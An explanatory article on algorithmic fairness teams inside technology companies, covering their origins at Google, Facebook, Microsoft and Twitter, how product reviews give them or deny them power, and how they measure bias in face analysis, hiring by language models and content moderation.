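# Algorithmic fairness teams inside technology companies

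## What is an algorithmic fairness team, and how did technology companies come to have them?

An algorithmic fairness team is a group of employees whose job includes finding, measuring or reducing algorithmic bias in their own company's products. Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats social groups differently in ways that people consider unfair or harmful. Large technology companies began setting up such teams in the late 2010s, including Ethical AI at Google, the Society and AI Lab at Facebook, and META at Twitter. The industry considers their work part of "responsible AI", which also covers transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

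Job advertising is an everyday example. Facebook chooses who sees an ad with machine-learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. The journalist Karen Hao (2021) explains in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that if women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, a model that learns from clicks will show those ads to more women. Few people would object to that, but the same model may show an engineering vacancy mostly to men, because men clicked on such ads more often in the past. No engineer programmed it to do so, and a woman who would have applied never learns that the vacancy existed. Two Facebook research managers, Kloumann and Tannen (2021), warned in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* that a system that appears to perform well on average can still perform poorly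 for some groups, and recommended looking at the results group by group.

A fairness team deals with how a company's product affects its users and other people. Outsiders easily confuse this work with that of other departments, such as the workforce diversity office, which deals with hiring and promotion. The same employees may care about both. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the computer scientists who led Google's Ethical AI team, also pressed managers about the treatment of women in the research division. According to Tom Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Gebru believed that a diverse team was more likely to spot problems.

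Content moderators decide which posts and pictures stay up. A fairness team may test whether the software that helps them makes more mistakes about one group than another. Simonite reports that a model for detecting nudity and violence at Clarifai, an AI startup, disproportionately flagged pictures of people of color. The company had trained it partly on pornography, and people of color were overrepresented in the training images.

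Lawyers and compliance staff check whether the company is breaking a law, but much bias is probably legal. For example, Google's Ethical AI team raised the problem that Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. Fairness and compliance work still overlap, and Facebook listed fairness among the expectations that guide its internal privacy review. Teams that work on catastrophic AI risk have less in common with fairness teams. They ask whether an advanced system could cause a disaster for everyone, by helping somebody build a weapon or by escaping human control, whereas a fairness team asks whom an otherwise working product serves worse.

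### How a product gets built and released

In a large technology company, the product team has most of the power over a product. The team consists of the managers and engineers who build the product, control its schedule and are responsible for its use or revenue. Executives give them a budget and a target, usually a number such as daily users. Engineers build a version, test it on a small share of users, compare the results with those for everyone else, and release it widely if the results are good. There may be a launch review before the release, and it matters a great deal whether the product must pass it or the team is only advised to pass it.

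Hao describes how Facebook developed and released its models, drawing partly on the account of Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018. Teams trained each new model on an internal platform called FBLearner Flow, whether it was meant to reorder posts or to catch posts that broke the rules. They tested it on a small subset of users and tracked likes, comments and shares. If engagement (any use of Facebook) fell too far, they discarded the model. Otherwise they released it and kept monitoring, and engineers got notices every few days when likes or comments were down. The ads engineers had cut the time needed to build, train and test a model from six to eight weeks to one. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using FBLearner Flow and had trained over a million models on it.

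That loop does not measure how a model treats different groups. A change that made a model fairer but reduced engagement would have to pass the same test as any other change, and might well fail. Hao reported that fairness testing was still largely optional at Facebook in 2021. No team working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to do it, and the company still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. Former employees told her how hard it was to get money or support for work that did not directly improve growth.

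Simonite reports that Mitchell sometimes wrote code herself for Google product teams that wanted safeguards, because engineers were not regularly available for the work. Neither the product teams nor the people advising them had engineers to spare.

A fairness team tends to sit outside the teams that build products. At Facebook it was part of a central responsible AI group and worked with product teams across the company. Microsoft (2021) described a structure meant to bring this work closer to product teams. A "hub" of central bodies set policy, while the "spokes" included Responsible AI Champs, employees whom company leaders appointed within engineering and sales teams to spot issues early. Even with this structure, the product teams still had to make any changes.

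### Where the teams came from

Academics were researching algorithmic fairness before technology companies hired people to work on it. In 2014 a small group of them started an annual workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. Moritz Hardt, one of its founders, told Simonite that most colleagues then assumed humans were biased and algorithms weren't, and that "people thought it was silly to work on this."

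Public embarrassments changed that. In 2015 Google apologized after its Photos app labeled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, made more false predictions of reoffending for Black people than for white people. Its developer disputed the analysis. By then the workshop filled a hall at New York University's law school. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission attended, and Microsoft and Google were its corporate sponsors. In February 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, published the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial face-analysis services, including IBM's and Microsoft's, were far less accurate for Black women than for white men.

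Technology companies also faced controversies in 2018 that had little to do with bias. In March, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract and then published seven principles for its AI work, which at the time ruled out weapons and surveillance. Microsoft published six principles that Simonite calls less specific, including "inclusiveness" and "accountability." In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) review 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI. They start their search in 2018, which they treat as the year when most technology companies began engaging actively in it, but they don't try to establish that date.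 The earliest groups at Microsoft and Google are a little older.

Microsoft had a research group called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), which Gebru joined in the summer of 2017. Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of data, was one of its co-founders, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Kate Crawford*. Microsoft also had a company-wide committee called Aether, whose experts on AI, ethics, law and policy advised senior leaders. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. Microsoft gives the founding year as 2017, which Horvitz's page also calls the committee's first year, so the two dates may only reflect different starting points. In 2019 the committee helped form an Office of Responsible AI, which took over much of the routine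 work.

At Google, the push came from employees. Mitchell arrived from Microsoft in 2016 to work on bias full time and found the company nervous about the subject. Managers had held up its first research paper on fairness for months while they debated whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by computer code. Her first project there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, took rounds of meetings with lawyers. The Ethical AI team began in 2017, when two colleagues asked her to become their manager, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous," Alex Hanna, one of its researchers, told the reporters. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018, and the team grew to about a dozen people. Throughout, Google also had a handful of similar teams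 with closer ties to its business priorities.

Facebook's team began when Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of the company's machine learning, to look into how its algorithms affected society. In April 2018 Quiñonero started the Society and AI Lab with five people. One of them, Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias, which Facebook presented at its developer conference in May. According to Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI*, the company also announced there that it had a special team for AI ethics.

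The lab's original brief was wide, and its members discussed political polarization as well as bias. Hao dates the narrowing to September 20, 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the lab's creation. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. Quiñonero came out of the meeting with AI bias as his top priority, more money and a bigger team. Hao concludes that Facebook wanted to protect its growth and head off regulation. The company disputes this; a spokesperson told her, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." The timing supports Hao's explanation of why the lab's focus changed, but it is weaker evidence of why the lab existed, since Schroepfer had set it up five months before that meeting.

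Twitter came later. Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, left in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a startup that helped companies audit their models. Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) reports that Twitter hired her team away two months later. She became director of META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability). Twitter said the team's findings might lead it to change the product, or even remove an algorithm, but would not always produce visible changes. IBM and LinkedIn made their fairness work public largely through software. IBM released a free toolkit, AI Fairness 360, in 2018, and LinkedIn released one of its own in 2020, though neither date marks the founding of a team.

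These origins left the teams with different strengths. Mitchell and her colleagues had persuaded their company to create their group, and they had unusual freedom to choose their research but little authority over engineers on other teams. Quiñonero got money and the chief executive's attention, and in return his team worked on the problem the chief executive had picked.

Elsewhere in the industry, companies often had no fairness team for some years. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, most fairness testing was done by motivated individuals or by developers reacting to a public incident. Some found a bias "by happenstance" or began checking after a chat at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onward describe specialized jobs and established procedures much more often. The trend is probably real, but the evidence is largely what practitioners told interviewers. Only nine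 of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft.

### When a company overrules its fairness team

A company overrules its fairness team when someone with the power to act receives a finding and refuses, weakens or indefinitely delays the recommended action. The refusal need not be in writing. In 2017 Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force to ask whether maximizing engagement was adding to political polarization. The task force was not a fairness team, but it was in much the same position. It found a correlation and proposed remedies, some of which it admitted were "antigrowth". Most did not move forward, and the task force disbanded. Hao's account relies on documents that the *Wall Street Journal* had reviewed, and Facebook disputed the *Journal*'s reporting.

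Weakening is harder to recognize from outside. Suppose a team finds that a speech recognizer fails twice as often on one accent and asks the product team to hold the release until the gap closes. The product team instead releases on schedule and adds a line to the help page, which lets the company truthfully say that it acted on the finding.

Delaying a fairness team's work can do as much damage as refusing it, or none, depending on the outcome. According to people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, Gebru wanted in the spring of 2020 to study whether pedestrian detection at Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, worked equally well for all skin tones. Google's lawyers asked her team to talk to Waymo first, Waymo's staff wanted to know what the researchers would do with the results, and the meetings went on for months before the team could go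 ahead. A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". Because the study was eventually permitted, this was obstruction at most. Managers can also stop research outright or keep it from being published. In November 2020, a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Stopping or suppressing research goes further than refusing a recommendation, because it can keep findings from anyone who might have acted on them.

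Companies often fail to act on advice without anyone deciding against it, which is hard to call overruling. "It was like people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened," Mitchell said of her early days at Google. At Facebook, according to Hao, performance reviews and salaries depended on finishing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance. When employees drop their own proposals, there is no refusal on record. Counts of documented cases will therefore miss many of these outcomes and overrepresent the most bitter disputes, because those are the ones people leak.

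It also matters whether staff were reporting a measured bias or raising a broader ethical objection. A measured bias finding compares a system's results for different groups. Facebook first tried Fairness Flow on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers, and Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias in its artificial intelligence* reported that the test looked at the quality of recommendations for men, for women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook did not say whether it had found any bias. Other people with access to the data can repeat such a measurement, and engineers can try to close a gap. A broader ethical objection is a claim that the company should not build or sell something, or should not do so yet, and equal results for every group may not resolve it. Discussing Facebook's recommendations of extremist groups, Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital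 Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, asked Hao, "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?"

Many real cases mix the two. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Part of the reasoning was technical, since the software would have had to work in uncontrolled conditions on patrol. The company had also come to think that the public needed to debate the technology and legislators needed to regulate it, and greater accuracy would not have changed that.

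## What are fairness teams asked to do, and what can they decide?

A fairness team's authority depends mostly on its mandate, the job the company has formally given it. Companies give these teams four main kinds of job: publishing research, building tools that measure bias, advising product teams, and writing or enforcing company rules. Many teams do more than one. Usually only teams that write or enforce rules can stop a product, and even their power to do so is limited.

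### Four kinds of mandate

The Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a team of researchers, applied scientists and linguists inside Microsoft Research, has a research mandate. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), its members study how to measure the harms of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or audio). They argue that a company has to define a contested concept precisely before counting instances of it. Otherwise, two teams that both measure "stereotyping" may be measuring different things. Such research can change how the industry tests for bias, but product managers don't have to act on it. Google describes a more direct link between research and products. It stated that its more than 300 published papers on AI risk inform the evaluations it runs before a launch (Google, 2025).

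Joaquin Quiñonero Candela started Facebook's Society and AI Lab at the chief technology officer's request. The lab developed Fairness Flow, a measurement tool that engineers elsewhere in the company could run on their own models, but product teams did not have to use it.

Microsoft Digital, the company's IT department, has a Responsible AI Team that mainly advises. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the department, describes how its Responsible AI Champs help engineers assess their projects and comment on the designs. The department had more than 80 AI projects under way. A vice president and a division lead connect the team to the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

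Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for AI products, and decides which uses of AI to restrict. The article about Microsoft Digital describes the office as reporting "into" the board of directors, which would be an unusually high reporting line. The phrase may only mean that a board committee gets regular updates, as the 2025 report describes.

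### A product's path through review

Suppose Microsoft were building the speech recognizer that fails twice as often on one accent, for use in dictation. The company rewrote its Standard in the year to mid-2026. The new version has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI that it deploys. The archived text of the previous version, from 2022, sets out in detail what a product team had to do about fairness (Microsoft, 2024), though the details may have changed since.

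The engineers start by registering the system in an internal portal while they are still designing it. They describe the product and name the champion who should review it. Some answers, such as a plan to release the product outside the company, trigger further requirements.

The product team must then complete an impact assessment that identifies the groups that might get worse service. Under the 2022 rules, these include combinations, such as older women with a regional accent. The team needs its reviewers' approval before development starts, so a reviewer can delay the project by withholding approval. Each division's compliance process determines who the reviewers are, and at Microsoft Digital they include the champions.

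The product team then sets its own fairness targets for the minimum performance for every group and the maximum gap between groups. It might cap each group's error rate at 10 percent and the gap between any two groups at 3 percentage points. If the recognizer gets 6 percent of words wrong for most speakers and 12 percent wrong for people with the accent, it misses both targets.

Missing these targets does not stop the release. The product team has to reconsider its training data and design. If helping one group seems to lower overall performance, "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs," according to Microsoft's rules, and the team is told to consult its attorney. The team must then document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, such as background noise, and tell customers which groups the product may serve less well. A line on a help page about an accent the product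 handles less well would be part of complying with the rules.

The product goes through a second, more thorough assessment before release. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security and privacy take part if it uses generative AI or falls into a sensitive category. According to the 2025 report, experts at this stage give product teams "recommendations and requirements". Unlike a recommendation, a requirement can delay a launch until the team meets it. The product goes live once it has cleared all the reviews, so in an ordinary case the assigned reviewers sign off and no executive needs to look at it.

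Microsoft has made a firmer commitment about other risks. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which AI developers describe their safeguards, the company promised to pause development and deployment of its most advanced models if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. The 2022 rules on equal quality of service do not include a promise to pause.

### Who can block a product?

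A dictation tool would probably stay on this ordinary route, but if the same speech recognizer scored job interviews, the product team would have to report it as a "sensitive use". Much everyday bias meets none of the three triggers for a sensitive-use review in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026): a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights.

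Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real case in which a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. A Microsoft employee submitted all three through a central tool. A champion and the Office of Responsible AI gathered the facts and assessed the risks with the sales staff and the customer. In such cases they also look for earlier decisions that might settle the matter, and they can either give advice themselves or escalate. Here they escalated all three uses to a working group of Aether, the expert committee that advises Microsoft's senior leaders.

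The working group refused to support the traffic stops, partly because police might wrongly detain women and members of minorities, whom the software misidentifies more often. The agency dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problem. But Microsoft agreed to build a trial version for use inside the prisons, provided that humans kept control, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

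The working group's decision seems to have been enough in this case. A new, high-stakes case can go up to the full Aether committee and then to the company's senior leadership team, which decides. So the experts can block a project only if the executives above them don't overrule them. Microsoft's wording is ambiguous about how binding a refusal is, since the module also describes teams that "were advised to not proceed". The module is undated, and Aether's role may have changed. The company also claims to have declined to build and deploy some other AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

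The Office of Responsible AI's firmest power is defining "restricted uses", which it does before any product team comes to it. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, a use in a restricted category "cannot proceed", so no one has to argue against it case by case. While preparing for the European Union's AI Act, Microsoft added restricted uses to match the practices that the law prohibits, such as social scoring, or rating people by their behavior.

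Google reviews its launches under its AI Principles, which it revised in 2025. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, approves the release of new models. Products built on those models go through central risk reviews by experts and through other forums for particular kinds of application. The Launch Review forum presumably also has the formal power to block a release, but it is unclear from Google's description whether a fairness specialist has a vote.

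### What staff said about their own power

Company documents describe how a review should go. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) instead draws on interviews with 26 professionals who do the work at eight technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies and half at companies that mainly serve businesses. All 26 were in the United States, and 18 worked at firms with at least 80,000 employees. Their work covered AI ethics in general, including fairness, toxic content and explaining automated decisions.

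These employees had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a gap requires little of a product team, but closing it may mean giving up features or time. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a major launch three months before the release date and recalled the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Another participant's team had built a fairness metric into the platform the company used to test product changes, but found that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

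When ethics staff and a product team disagreed, the product team made the final decision. In one case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because they feared misuse. The product team saw the feature as a selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Formal release procedures helped by letting staff require essential changes before a launch and schedule others for later versions. Senior leaders at companies with these procedures also read the documents closely enough to flag data that looked cherry-picked. One such procedure was voluntary at first, with staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, until leadership made it compulsory.

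Several participants did not want the final say. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated by the compromises but thought product managers should decide, since a product also has to be useful and affordable. Describing these participants only as powerless ethicists would therefore be too simple. Some people may not want authority, while others may have learned to describe their job without it because they never had it. Ahlawat and colleagues found some of both.

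Staff got more done when they could present an ethical problem as a legal risk, a product flaw or a public relations crisis, which the company already cared about. The study's title refers to the resulting narrow ethics, which covers whatever fits those descriptions. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix badly hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. Ahlawat and colleagues call this decoupling, the sociologists' term for a company keeping a formal policy or office to look legitimate to outsiders while its daily work goes on unchanged. The term only partly fits their evidence, since some interventions did change products.

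An earlier study, *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023), found people doing much of this work without a mandate. The researchers spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers. They interviewed 17 of them and then held five workshops, in which 12 people, half of them new to the study, compared experiences and sketched how collaboration ought to work.

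The participants did a lot of what the researchers call "bridging", which meant explaining fairness to colleagues from other professions and reconciling the different ways each profession would measure it. One machine-learning engineer wrote teaching materials in their spare time. Participants also used "piggybacking", attaching fairness work to something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment. Engineers respected numbers, so participants expressed fairness in numbers. They worried that this would compromise their values in the long run, because some kinds of unfairness are hard to count. They were also frustrated that so much of the work was invisible to their employers.

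Both studies rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own jobs, which the researchers did not check against company records. People who feel thwarted may be more eager to talk. Many potential participants in the 2023 study dropped out, which the researchers attributed partly to the sensitivity of the subject. Still, the two groups recruited separately and heard similar accounts, and Ahlawat and colleagues heard them even from staff at companies with established procedures.

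### Lawyers, privacy staff and security staff

Lawyers have the power that fairness teams most often lack. An interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study advised using the legal department as "the arbitrator", because a single lawyer who declares something a regulatory requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." The researchers deliberately excluded legal and policy teams, so this is an outsider's view, and a company lawyer might describe much more negotiation. But the claim fits Microsoft's 2022 rules, which require a product team to consult an attorney when it faces a trade-off between fairness and performance.

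When fairness teams rely on lawyers, their goals can shift toward legal compliance. Some participants had seen this happen, and it left less time for matters such as explaining decisions to users. One said the team was now doing the right thing for the company and not for the people who would use the products.

Privacy and security reviews were part of the release process before AI ethics reviews were. A participant at a company with a mature process described the responsible AI review as one more review that product teams had to get through, alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. Security staff also have an established way of ranking problems. Outsiders can report flaws to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which in 2025 received more than 11,000 submissions and opened over 600 full cases on AI safety or security. Its staff judge flaws against a published severity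 scale, which also covers some kinds of harmful content. A performance gap between two accents is harder to rank because people disagree about how large a gap is acceptable.

Privacy laws have not always given privacy staff much influence over products. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that technology companies keep privacy staff away from important product decisions and respond to vague laws with paperwork. His example is the EU's data protection law, which allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests" and leaves the company's own professionals much room to decide what those are. If he is right, a legal duty to consider fairness would not strengthen fairness teams unless the law were specific about results.

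### Central teams and embedded staff

A central team can apply the same standard to every product, and its members do not work for the manager whose launch they might delay. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses before release, operates independently of product teams for its riskiest products. The drawback is that a central team is distant from the products. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues about a central team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Product teams sometimes kept release dates secret from ethics staff. In one case, the staff had no access to a test version that matched what customers would use, and had to write software to collect the product's answers from outside.

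Fairness employees embedded in product teams know the code and the release dates, but they also work closely with the people who want to ship, which may make it harder to object. Microsoft's champions are meant to help engineers with their assessments and to review them, so the same person may coach a project and then judge it.

Microsoft combines the two arrangements. It makes a vice president in each major part of the business accountable for following the rules there, and these executives sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. Unlike a central fairness team, they can give orders to engineers. They are also responsible for the success of their business, including launching on time. Employees who think their managers are ignoring a danger can go around them, and Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

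Some central teams make up for the shortage of people by distributing software. One company in the study offered its product teams a shared measurement service so that they would all measure a problem the same way. Such tools reach far more products than a dozen specialists could, although product managers can ignore a number on a dashboard more easily than a person in a meeting.

### What the companies have reported since

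The number of reviews has grown a lot. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. To handle this volume, the company has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns its requirements. Whoever writes those questions now has a good deal of influence over how much scrutiny a product gets. This fits the shift toward set procedures described in the 2026 review of 161 studies.

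Sensitive-use reviews are rarer. Microsoft did more than 450 in the same year, out of over 1,900 since 2019. It breaks the recent ones down by technology and type of customer, but not by outcome. More than 30 percent involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30 percent were custom products for particular clients. The reviews Microsoft describes at length ended in a release, as with Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Reviewers and the company's red team identified the main risks, the product team ran tests and added safeguards, and Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June. If nearly everything passes, reviewers may be approving products with little scrutiny, or teams may be fixing problems early because they know a review is coming. A count of refusals and delays would help to tell these apart.

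Fairness gets less attention in these reports than the teams' origins would suggest. The main risks Microsoft lists for its Cowork agent are manipulation by attackers, harmful content and inaccuracy, although the agent refuses to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. The clearest fairness test is in the 2025 report, where Microsoft checked how well its small Phi-4 model transcribed speech from people of different genders and ages in several languages, and found very small differences. Google names child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information as key areas for its policies. That list is not exhaustive, so it is weak evidence about what Google tests, but it suggests which risks the company most wants the public to know it is handling.

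Companies also make concessions for child safety that fairness staff have struggled to win. While testing the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that it might depict children when nobody had asked for them, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. The company made its filters stricter and judged the change worthwhile, even though it knew they would also block some harmless pictures.

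## What kinds of bias do they find, and how do they measure it?

Fairness teams find most bias through disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance separately for each group instead of only on average. A team runs the system on a sample of cases for which it knows the right answer and each person's group, then computes the same metric for every group. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues at LinkedIn describe such comparisons as central to fairness analysis in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). The arithmetic is easy, but choosing which metric to compare is harder, and a company often doesn't know which groups its users belong to.

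### Unequal error rates

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Two existing collections of test photos would have been a poor guide, because people with lighter skin made up 80 percent of one and 86 percent of the other. The researchers instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they evaluated the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. The programs misclassified these shares of each group:

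| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right about 94 percent of the time overall, but that average hid large differences between groups. Darker-skinned women were 21 percent of the people in the test but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes, depending on the program. Splitting the results by gender alone or skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7 percent of all women and 12.9 percent of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women. Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so it would have been misleading to describe it simply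 as worse on dark skin.

One possible explanation was that the African parliaments had published poorer photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and showed a wide range of skin types. Every mistake the Microsoft program made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman. They could not tell whether skin color itself caused the errors or whether the training photos had lacked certain face shapes and hairstyles. These products are almost a decade old, so the results are weak evidence about face analysis today. The method of testing combinations of groups has lasted longer, and Microsoft adopted it in its 2022 rules.

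A detection program, such as one that looks for posts that break the rules, can flag a harmless post, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the program flags. Fairness teams measure the two errors separately because a program can make many errors of one kind and few of the other for the same group.

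### Who gets the job, and who gets seen

When a product has no agreed right answer, the team compares what each group receives. Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did the same with 14 language models. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

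OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points in an earlier experiment with real Fortune 500 employers. Of the 13 newer models, four showed no significant racial gap and nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine gaps are not significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

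Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after their initial training on text, but they did not test this, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used fewer résumés, 210 for 14 jobs, and asked four models for judgments in six ways, including yes-or-no answers, scores and rankings. They found little or no bias linked to names that signaled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. When they asked a model to choose between two résumés, however, their order affected its choice.

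Earlier audits had conflicting results. Roy and colleagues cite a large one from 2025 in which several models scored women's names higher and Black men's names lower. Together, the recent results are good evidence that language models no longer generally give applicants lower scores for having a Black-sounding name. They are weaker evidence about hiring products, because a real application contains many other clues to a person's background, and an employer's software may use a different model and different instructions.

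Companies also distribute attention through recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, products or posts people see. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built these systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The systems have to serve both video makers, who want an audience, and viewers, who want videos they like, so giving every group of makers equal exposure may give some viewers worse recommendations. The software also treats a video with an early audience as popular and then shows it to more people. Twitter's team examined exposure on a smaller scale when it tested which people the company's image-cropping software kept in photo previews.

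### Dialect and language in content moderation

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied how classifiers treat tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. They trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets that paid workers had labeled for offensiveness or abuse. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, which is more typical of white users. The second wrongly marked 26.0 percent of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of those in white-aligned English. Both were also much more likely to miss an offensive or abusive tweet if it was in white-aligned English.

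A team that compared only accuracy could have reached the opposite conclusion. The first classifier got 94.3 percent of the tweets in African American English right, and 87.5 percent of the others. This is probably because workers had labeled most of the tweets in the dialect offensive, so a classifier could score well by flagging nearly every tweet in it.

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment on the labeling. They asked workers about 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Workers who weren't told said that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent among those who were. The experiment shows that the labels depended on what the workers knew about the speaker. It doesn't establish which labels were right, because three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have changed their answers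 to avoid seeming prejudiced. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets, so the problem was not limited to these two collections.

Newer moderation systems still have trouble with words whose meaning depends on who is speaking and why. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems, from a keyword list to two current language models built for moderation. They used pairs of messages that share a slur or swear word but differ in meaning, such as an insult and an expression of solidarity. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two messages apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven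 languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

Sabadin and colleagues also found that if a company reports only false positives, the language its system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A system that recognizes almost nothing in a language will rarely flag its speakers wrongly, but it will also fail to protect them from abuse. Two of the three researchers work for a company, Tuteliq. The team tested no large platform's own system, so the results point to a risk in the technology but don't measure how any social network performs.

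### Stereotypes and erasure in generated text and images

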